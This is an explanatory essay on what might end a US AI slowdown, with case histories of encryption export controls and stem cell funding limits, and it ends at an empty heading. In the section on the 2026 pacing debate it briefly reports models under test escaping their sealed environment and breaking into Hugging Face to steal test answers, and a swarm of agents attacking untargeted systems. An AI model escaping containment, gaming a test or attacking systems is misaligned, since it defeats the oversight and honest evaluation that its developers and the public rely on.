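# What would break a national AI slowdown: fiscal, military and supply-chain pressures

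## What a national AI slowdown is and how it could end

A national AI slowdown is a deliberate government limit on how fast companies develop frontier AI, meaning the strongest general-purpose models of the day and their stronger successors. People and firms could go on using existing models much as before. A slowdown is easily confused with a pause, which is a full stop for a time, or a moratorium, which is a declared temporary halt that may or may not have a law behind it. "Pacing", the word proponents adopted in 2026, is milder than either because companies keep training new models but take long enough over each step for safety work to keep up.

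No country has a binding AI slowdown as of December 2026. The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, has a voluntary accord and a few state safety laws, and one company has delayed its next training run. Evidence about what would make a government abandon a slowdown therefore has to come from older restrictions on other technologies and from the size of the commercial, military and supply-chain interests in AI.

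### What a government could restrict

The most direct target of a slowdown is the training run, the weeks or months in which tens of thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data to produce a new model. A government can ban runs above a certain size, require a licence for them, or impose a wait between runs. It can also restrict how a company uses a finished model, for example by temporarily barring its use in writing code and designing experiments for its successor. Governments can ration chips or refuse to export them, and can limit the data centres that house them, which need land, permits and a lot of electricity.

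Most proposals target compute, the processing power that builds and runs AI models, because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. Ideas spread through papers and people, and a trained model fits on a few storage drives. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects made by a handful of firms, and a large cluster of them draws enough power for an electricity company to notice. Computation can also be measured, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25. These thresholds trigger duties to report, test and document, but they don't cap compute.

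Limiting computing power is a less reliable way to control AI than it was in 2023. Much of the worry in 2026 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design and training of their own successors. A good part of that work is inference, the running of a finished model, so a cap on the size of training runs would not stop a company from using thousands of copies of an existing model for research. A cap on chips would slow that research, but it would also restrict every ordinary customer who depends on the same machines. Better methods also get more out of each operation, so a fixed threshold permits stronger models every year. For these reasons, the newer proposals include inspectors inside the companies as well as a count of the chips.

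### The pacing debate of 2026

An open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In 2026, AI companies began making such requests themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted the world to have the option to slow or briefly pause development. The same week, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that democratic governments must set the rules rather than leave companies to do so alone.

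In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 by a later count (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

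AI companies could presumably slow down without asking the federal government, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, so each keeps racing even if all would prefer a slower race. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies want a neutral party with government backing to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

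In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

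His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether the companies keep their commitments. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which requires government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

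President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within days of CEOs calling for one. He told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he posted that AI destroying humanity was a hoax, that only China was pleased by the campaign against AI, and that the one guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported the posts and said that share prices had slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive and thought major legislation unlikely before a major incident.

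Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia committed their companies to four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these layers limits how fast companies develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

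Dave Karpf had already attacked self-policing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replied that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expected evaluators either to end up working for the companies they watch or to be outmatched. He drew an analogy to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

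Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. It proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants the federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

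Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model until January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its makers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not ready by January. Separately, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It is also moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and security work, and for 14 days after training any model that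 advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on better ones.

Six weeks is a real sacrifice among companies that are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart", but Anthropic can cancel it at any time. State laws do not fill the gap. In September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state frontier-safety laws published a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe and urged the laboratories to organise it, which suggests that their own laws are not enough.

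### How a restriction ends

If the United States adopted an AI slowdown, it could end through repeal, waiver, lapse or non-enforcement, or because companies evaded it or moved abroad. Different people could bring about each of these outcomes.

Repeal is the formal way to end a slowdown, and its difficulty depends on the kind of rule. Congress can repeal a statute with the president's signature, or without it if two-thirds of both houses agree. An agency can withdraw its own regulation, but it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. A president can cancel an executive order within a day. Trump canceled Biden's AI order on returning to office in January 2025, and more than 16 months passed before he issued a fuller order of his own. Courts can also strike down a rule, even if the government wants to keep it.

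A waiver excuses someone from a rule without repealing it. The statute names who can grant one, usually the president or a cabinet secretary. The Commerce Department already works this way with export controls, which ban the sale of a technology abroad or require a license for it. In the summer of 2026, two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with such controls, before returning. Nolan described an administration that was restricting and releasing frontier systems with few rules and little transparency. The episode is the closest the United States has come to a compulsory hold on frontier AI, and the executive branch controlled both when it began and when it ended.

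A statute with an expiry date lapses on that date unless Congress renews it, so opponents only need to block a renewal vote. The ten-year federal ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons lapsed this way in 2004.

The president and the agencies can stop enforcing a slowdown, either openly or quietly. In January 2025 a law took effect that barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then extended the reprieve several times, although the law had not been repealed. Congress can get a similar result by giving the enforcing agency too little money to employ inspectors.

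Companies can undermine a slowdown by evading it or relocating. A laboratory under a compute cap could split a large training run into pieces below the threshold, rent chips in another country, or move its researchers there. Foreign rivals not covered by the rule can do the forbidden work themselves. The restriction then remains law while the activity it was meant to slow continues elsewhere, and legislators start to question its purpose.

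These ways of ending a slowdown give the president a great deal of power. The president cannot repeal a statutory slowdown, but can often waive it, decline to enforce it, or veto its renewal.

### A test for whether a restriction holds

It helps to have a way of keeping accounts. The following inequality is this reference's own bookkeeping and not a finding from the literature. A restriction holds while

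B + R > I + S + U

where B is the perceived benefit of the restriction, R the political cost of reversing it, I the lost income, S the loss of security against rivals, and U the loss of supply, as when a foreign country that provides chips, minerals or energy gains leverage or takes its business elsewhere. All five are quantities as the people who hold an exit see them. A large benefit that the president does not believe in counts for little while the president can suspend enforcement.

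Nobody can put the five terms in a common unit, so the inequality can't predict when a restriction will end. It can show which term changed when a restriction fell, and which terms are large for AI. R also differs between exits, and a restriction is likely to fail at the exit where R is lowest. For example, a senator who publicly votes to repeal a safety law may suffer considerable political damage, whereas an agency that quietly relaxes inspections suffers almost none.

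The events of September fit the scheme. Trump put B near zero, since he called the danger a hoax, and S very high, since he thinks a slowdown hands the lead to China. No law was in place, so R was negligible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looked at the same accounts and wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost". They differ mostly over B, the only term nobody can observe directly.

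### Why the costs can outgrow the benefit

The benefit of a slowdown is hard to see because it is a disaster that does not happen. If Amodei is right about the swarm and a slowdown prevents it, the 6 to 12 months will look the same as if he had been wrong. Amodei conceded that people could dismiss even the Hugging Face attack, which set off the debate, because it hurt no one and did little economic damage. The drawbacks of a slowdown are easier to see, since companies can report lost revenue every quarter and rivals release new models with test scores. Each month of a slowdown visibly adds to I and S, while support for B depends on an argument and the memory of a past scare.

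A second mechanism works through expectations. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, even if the government's aims never change. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott won the economics Nobel Prize (2004) partly for this work, and the prize committee's account applies it to tax rates and monetary policy.

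Their argument needs only two periods. A government chooses a policy for each, π1 and π2. People and firms respond with decisions x1 and x2, and S (here the welfare of society, not the security loss above) depends on all four. Because people look ahead, their early decisions depend on the later policy too: x1 = X1(π1, π2). Once the second period arrives, x1 is history. A government that then chooses afresh sets π2 so that

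∂S/∂x2 · ∂X2/∂π2 + ∂S/∂π2 = 0.

The best plan made at the outset sets a longer sum to zero. It adds the term

∂X1/∂π2 · (∂S/∂x1 + ∂S/∂x2 · ∂X2/∂x1),

which is the effect that the expected later policy has on early behaviour. The government that chooses afresh drops this term because the early behaviour has already happened. The two choices agree only where the term is zero.

One of their examples is a flood plain where society does best if nobody builds houses. But people know that once houses are there, the government will find it worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. So unless a law forbids building, people build the houses and the government builds the dams. Nobody has reason to believe an official who promises in advance not to build them.

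The flood plain problem also applies to a slowdown. A government might announce a two-year limit, hoping that companies will shift staff and money into safety research and that other countries will follow. If companies expect the government to lift the limit in the second year, they instead keep their capability teams together, order chips for the day it ends and open sites abroad. Foreign governments with the same expectation see no reason to match the limit. By the second year, the government faces idle chips, departing laboratories and rivals who never slowed, and lifting the limit really is the better choice. The expectation of reversal has raised I and S and so caused the reversal. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments do better to bind themselves by rules than to choose afresh each time. A binding rule is a way to raise R in the inequality.

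The theory does not fit in every respect. Kydland and Prescott assume a government whose goals stay the same, but a real government can lose an election to one that never made the promise. A government may also sensibly lift a limit because it has learned that the danger was smaller than it feared, which is not a broken commitment. Outsiders can find it hard to tell this from a broken commitment because they cannot see B in either case.

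### Restrictions that lasted

Examples of technology restrictions that collapsed under pressure from money or a foreign rival don't prove that AI limits are bound to fail. Working out how often such pressures end a restriction, and in what circumstances, also requires looking at the restrictions that survived them. If ten restrictions fell while facing strong foreign rivals but thirty others survived equally strong ones, the failure rate would be one in four, and the interesting question would be what protected the thirty.

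Lasting restraints on technology are harder to find. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, tried to list them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust". Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built, treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, and Japan's Tokugawa shoguns kept up a ban on firearms for 250 years. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need examination. He thinks people underrate restraint because weapons that were never built are less memorable than those that were.

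Only some cases on the list are useful for the comparison. Maas warns that motives are hard to recover. Some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of bureaucratic infighting. Worry about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure clearly decided the matter in only a few cases. A restriction that nobody wanted to break is weak evidence of how restrictions withstand pressure. In terms of the inequality, a restriction that held is informative when I, S or U was large. Many of the abandoned nuclear programmes meet this condition, since the states concerned had rivals and often the means to build weapons. Teller's bomb probably does not, because it is hard to name anyone who needed it.

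Maas did not think the historical record made restraint in AI likely. Technologies that states gave up on their own tended to have a distant, uncertain payoff and no profitable uses in the meantime. Often a single institution owned the whole effort, or the public disliked the technology. AI sells at every stage of its development, and many competing companies build it. Public aversion to AI also looked weak when Maas wrote in 2022, but it has changed more since then than the other conditions. By the end of November 2026, Lotz reported, calls for new restrictions on AI development were growing in Washington, where the balance of power was about to shift.

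## How US encryption export controls fell to lost sales and foreign rivals

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the Cold War the United States treated encryption equipment as a weapon. The State Department kept it on the munitions list, and American companies needed a licence naming the product and the customer to sell it abroad. In the 1990s encryption became common in office software and then in internet shopping. Between 1992 and 2000 the government gradually lifted most of the restrictions, while foreign companies sold products that American companies could not.

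### What the controls protected

The State Department relied on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, for advice on encryption. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains why even weak encryption worried the agency. An interception device has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If few people encrypt, encrypted messages stand out and the device records them, but if many do, recording them all fills the disks with messages that may be worthless. The NSA therefore had reason to fear ordinary office software with built-in encryption, even if the agency could break any single message.

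The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and found it expensive to maintain two versions of a product, so it often sold the weaker one everywhere. Whitfield Diffie helped invent the public-key cryptography that internet commerce relies on, and both he and Susan Landau worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems. They wanted the rules loosened further, which may have influenced their account of why the controls fell.

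Under munitions law, officials did not consider foreign availability, the ease with which buyers can get a restricted product from another country. They refused sales they judged militarily unwise even when the customer could buy an equivalent elsewhere. The Commerce Department, which controlled "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, had to consider foreign availability.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the work of trying them all. A personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month.

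### The Clipper chip and the 1996 bargain

The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in 1993 to give the public strong encryption without shutting out the police. The chip, meant first for telephones, used an 80-bit key. Federal agencies would hold a copy of the key and release it under a court order, an arrangement called key escrow. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) cites a 1994 poll in which 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. The same year, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that a user could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Few customers bought the chip.

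Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for advice. In 1996 the council's panel of sixteen experts concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Critics of the policy had expected the panel to back the administration, because it included many former officials and thirteen of its members held security clearances. The panel recommended relaxing the export controls step by step without abolishing them. It also recommended making it easy to export products with 56-bit keys, which used the Data Encryption Standard (DES) that the government had adopted in 1977.

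That autumn the administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. The president's memorandum (White House, 1996) cited the encryption market's importance to the American economy as one of the reasons. Commerce had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, so the move could have freed many products at once. But the accompanying executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), exempted encryption from that requirement. In it the president declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts were too secret for a court to review. The Justice Department also gained a vote on licences.

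The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they filed a business plan for building "key recovery" into later products. Key recovery would let officials with legal authority read encrypted contents without the user's knowledge. The Commerce Department would check the companies' progress every six months. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop key recovery.

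### How quickly the keys broke

Four weeks into the bargain, a graduate student at Berkeley showed how little a 40-bit key protected. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, announced that he had found one in just under three and a half hours. He had linked 250 idle workstations that together tested 100 billion keys an hour, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*. At that rate, testing every key would have taken 11 hours, but he happened to find the right one about a third of the way through.

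A 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to find than a 40-bit key. A network of tens of thousands of computers had needed 39 days to find one. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 and tested 88 billion keys a second. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

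An export limit on key length works only if there are keys that the NSA can break and a customer's rivals cannot. These demonstrations showed that such keys no longer existed. Two months after the EFF's machine succeeded, the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed exports with keys of 128 bits or more to banks, health organisations and online merchants in approved countries, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) records. By then, Diffie and Landau write, users around the world expected 128 bits as standard, since long keys seemed no more of a burden than short ones.

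### The foreign competitors

In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997 (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The researchers judged the foreign products to be, on average, as good as American ones. Some foreign companies used US export controls in their advertising, telling customers that American products meant red tape and possibly weak encryption.

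The count is weaker evidence of lost sales than lobbyists implied. It gives a product with a handful of users the same weight as one with millions, and only 167 of the 805 products used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets. When researchers repeated the survey in 2016, they found very few of the 1999 products, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *encryption survey*, though seventeen years is a long time for a software product to last.

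The controls could cost American companies more than encryption sales. Brokat, a German firm, entered internet banking because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than the exported versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market, yet encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The American companies had lost the whole banking contract because they could not export strong encryption, a small part of it. The Economic Strategy Institute estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The range is wide enough that the estimate is closer to a guess than a measurement, but the government had no better figure.

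Washington tried to close the gap by persuading other countries to adopt its limits. In 1997 the OECD, a group of rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. Late in 1998 the United States won some support in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls. Members agreed to free mass-market encryption products from controls only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits, though each government could decide how to apply the list. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American and British network that intercepted commercial communications, and many Europeans suspected the United States of spying for its companies. Governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed it to protect against American eavesdropping.

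### Congress, the courts and the reversal

Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in 1996 to remove most of the controls by statute. It eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House, and by 1999 it had passed all five committees with jurisdiction. Those 258 votes would not have been enough to override a veto, which takes 290 if every member votes. But to stop the bill, the president would have had to veto it on behalf of the intelligence agencies. Silicon Valley wanted the bill, and his vice president, Al Gore, was running for president and seeking its support.

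Lawsuits also threatened the controls, but more slowly. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a student, argued that the government could not require a licence to publish source code, because code is speech. A federal judge in California agreed in 1996, as did an appeals panel in 1999. A judge in Washington ruled for the government in a similar case brought by the engineer Phil Karn. The appeals court withdrew the Bernstein opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government changed the rules first and the court declared the case moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

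On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length after a single technical review. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Attorney General Janet Reno said the change substantially relaxed export controls, then answered "No" when a reporter asked whether it was a relaxation. She conceded that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said his department had written the first draft of the new policy, and that he would ask for a veto if SAFE passed. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into force on 14 January. When the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners that June, the administration matched it within weeks.

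### Which cause did the work

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants from the NSA, the Commerce Department, the White House, industry and privacy groups, and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets mattered most. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's working group on encryption, called industry the strongest voice and the biggest factor. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the court rulings mattered more. McConnell recalled that the policy papers sent to the president never treated the court cases as material, but he left his post in 1997, before the appeals ruling. The interviews also concern the end of key escrow that year, not the 1999 decision. They are good evidence that fear of lost sales mattered most in 1997, but weaker evidence about what ended the controls.

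Growing demand for encryption helps explain why the controls fell when they did, since foreign products had been available for years. A software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones, and the controls lasted six more years. In that time, encryption went from a specialist purchase to something every online shop and bank needed, so the same foreign products threatened much larger American sales.

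Foreign availability of strong encryption changed three terms in the inequality B + R > I + S + U. It lowered the benefit B, since a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption anyway, and it raised the lost income I. It also raised the security loss S, a point that officials found persuasive. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption, he preferred them to buy an American product rather than an Israeli, Russian or French one that his government knew nothing about.

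It is harder to say why the intelligence agencies retreated. Diffie and Landau argue that once officials defended the controls in public as a tool against criminals, their proposals came to serve police with court orders rather than the NSA, and the NSA's support cooled. The Pentagon also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, and manufacturers would not build strong encryption into products they could not export. Hamre's account fits this, but he was denying that the White House had sacrificed security to business and had every reason to present the change as the Pentagon's own idea. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden point to an aggressive NSA effort, begun around 2000, to break or covertly weaken internet encryption. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have begun this effort because it had lost the public argument. If so, the NSA needed the controls less partly because they had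 collapsed.

Most likely, lost sales created the pressure to loosen the controls and foreign rivals made them look pointless. The SAFE Act then gave the White House a reason to act in 1999 rather than later. By conceding most of what the bill would have required, the administration kept the power to write the rules, which a statute would have taken away.

The earlier concessions had made the controls harder to defend. Each set a limit that was out of date almost as soon as it took effect, and each made the next easier to demand, because a government that lets a foreign bank buy 128-bit encryption has trouble explaining why a foreign law firm may not. Hamre himself complained that the exceptions by country, sector and key length had become so complex that people made mistakes. But the concessions also delayed the end of the controls. The 1996 bargain divided the industry for a while, and it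 might have held longer if 56-bit keys had stayed hard to break.

### What survived, and what it cost later

The government kept the controls that burdened exporters least. Companies still had to submit each product for a one-time review, report many foreign sales afterwards, and get a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments. Exports to seven countries listed as sponsors of terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria) remained banned. Washington soon dropped the licence requirement for sales to governments in the European Union and eight other countries. The attacks of 11 September 2001 greatly increased the perceived benefit of restricting encryption, and Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls, but he found no support from the Bush administration or in Congress and dropped the idea within weeks.

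Weak encryption outlasted the rules that had required it. Web servers kept supporting the old export-grade options so that old browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an attacker between a browser and a server could trick them into using the short keys of the 1990s. These 512-bit public keys were far weaker than their length suggests, and an attacker could break one with rented computers. Browser makers and website operators had to remove options that no law had required for fifteen years.

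### What carries over to AI

Encryption was unusually hard to contain because anyone could copy it. Philip Zimmermann's free program PGP spread around the world soon after its release in the United States, and a competent foreign programmer could write an equivalent from published research. Frontier training needs scarce chips, whose export the United States already restricts, so a foreign company cannot replace an American laboratory as easily as Brokat replaced Netscape. Finished models are more like PGP because anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best of these trail the strongest closed models by months. During a slowdown, foreign substitutes would therefore be available almost at once for AI slightly behind the frontier, but much later for frontier AI.

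In other respects an AI slowdown would be more exposed than the encryption controls were. Those controls limited what American companies could sell abroad but left them free to improve their products at home. A slowdown would limit improvement, which would give rivals time to catch up. Encryption was also a small part of most products that contained it, whereas an AI company's customers pay for the model's ability, so a rival with a better model competes for the whole sale. The NSA, the FBI and the Pentagon supported the encryption controls from the start, while an AI slowdown would start without a comparable defender inside the government, at least under President Trump.

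A slowdown's main advantage over the encryption controls is industry opinion. Nearly all the large software companies opposed the controls, while Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a legal speed limit on AI. Such support can be short-lived. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, joined the key-recovery alliance in 1996 but attacked the policy in the *New York Times* a year later.

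## How limits on stem cell research were bypassed by rival funders

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged organs, but extracting them destroys the embryo. From August 2001 to March 2009, the US government refused to fund research on newly extracted cells. Unlike encryption controls, which had stopped American companies from selling what their foreign rivals sold, this rule allowed the research to continue with other funding. It lasted until a president who disagreed with it took office.

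### What the 2001 rule covered

In 1995, Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which barred federal funding of research that creates or destroys human embryos. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, whose team first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, therefore used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. According to *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), a government lawyer concluded in 1999 that the amendment did not cover experiments on cells that others had already extracted, because the cells are not embryos. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited applications in 2000, but President George W. Bush's administration put them on hold.

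On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that are each grown from one embryo and keep dividing in the laboratory. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), he chose lines "where the life and death decision has already been made" so that taxpayer money would not encourage the destruction of more embryos. The rule did not limit private, state or local funding.

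Bush promised more than 60 stem cell lines. By 2004 the NIH had listed 78 that met his criteria, but 16 had failed to grow into usable lines, according to a *Fact Sheet* from the Department of Health and Human Services. A later White House fact sheet in the archive of the American Presidency Project put the number available at 21. Companies owned some of the lines and would not share them on terms academics could accept, a scientist told HeraldNet in 2001. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the lines, making them poorly suited to treating patients. The rule was therefore much more restrictive in practice than on paper, and became more so as laboratories elsewhere produced better lines.

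### States and donors fill the gap

The NIH spent less than $25 million on embryonic stem cells in fiscal 2003, according to Scientific American's *California Bets Big on Stem Cell Research*, so a rival funder needed relatively little money to match it. In November 2004, 59 percent of California voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research over ten years, or about $295 million a year. State analysts put the total cost with interest at $6 billion. The measure also added a right to conduct stem cell research to the state constitution. Its backers meant it "to repudiate" Bush's rule, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in California Healthline's *Approval of Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research Examined*.

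Other states feared losing their scientists to California. Knight (2004), in *California Says 'Yes' to Stem-Cell Research*, wrote that biologists who wanted to work on embryonic cells now only had to move there. Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey began funding the research in 2005 and 2006, and Maryland and New York followed. States now compete for data centres in much the same way. Louisiana instead banned the use of embryos in research. But the restrictive states mostly had little of this research to lose, and states with strong life sciences tended to be permissive.

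Private donors moved faster than the states. Harvard and several other institutions raised large sums, and Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly equalled public funding in the years after the rule. The private money was awkward to use because scientists who also held federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from other work.

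Researchers could also go abroad. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell biologist, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001 while the US government was still deciding what to fund. More researchers stayed and found foreign partners. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015) that almost 30 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, mostly from countries with permissive rules. People in the field in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that America's political struggles had given them an opportunity.

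### What American science lost

Furman and colleagues estimated the loss by counting how often later papers cited the founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. For comparison, they counted citations to early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became a major field at about the same time and that the rule did not affect. After 2001, American work on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 percent below the level this comparison predicted, with most of the shortfall in the first three years. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely between 2004 and 2007, while those at other universities did not.

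The loss to American research is hard to find over the whole decade. Vakili and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. Americans contributed to 34 percent of them, the same share as in RNA interference. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 31 percent in 2006–2008, though the 22 percent figure is shaky because only 42 papers appeared worldwide in the field's first five years. Extracting new stem cell lines, the work Bush had most wanted to keep off the federal budget, did suffer somewhat in the United States, and laboratories in permissive countries did more of it.

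State money came too late to explain most of the recovery. Lawsuits delayed California's bonds until 2007, and by then only a small part of the money that states had approved had reached laboratories. Private donors and foreign partners must have done more at first. The effect of state funding appears from about 2007, when publications rose sharply in states that had funded the research early and declined in states that never did.

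Bush's stated aim was to keep taxpayers' money out of the destruction of embryos, and the bypass did not defeat it. An AI slowdown has a more demanding aim, which is to slow the work itself, whoever pays for it. Withholding federal grants would hardly affect frontier AI, which private investors fund. If one state limited AI work, others would be encouraged to offer AI laboratories what California offered biologists. A slowdown would therefore have to bind private companies in every state. It would also have to cover Americans' work abroad to stop them from collaborating with laboratories there.

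### Two vetoes and a substitute

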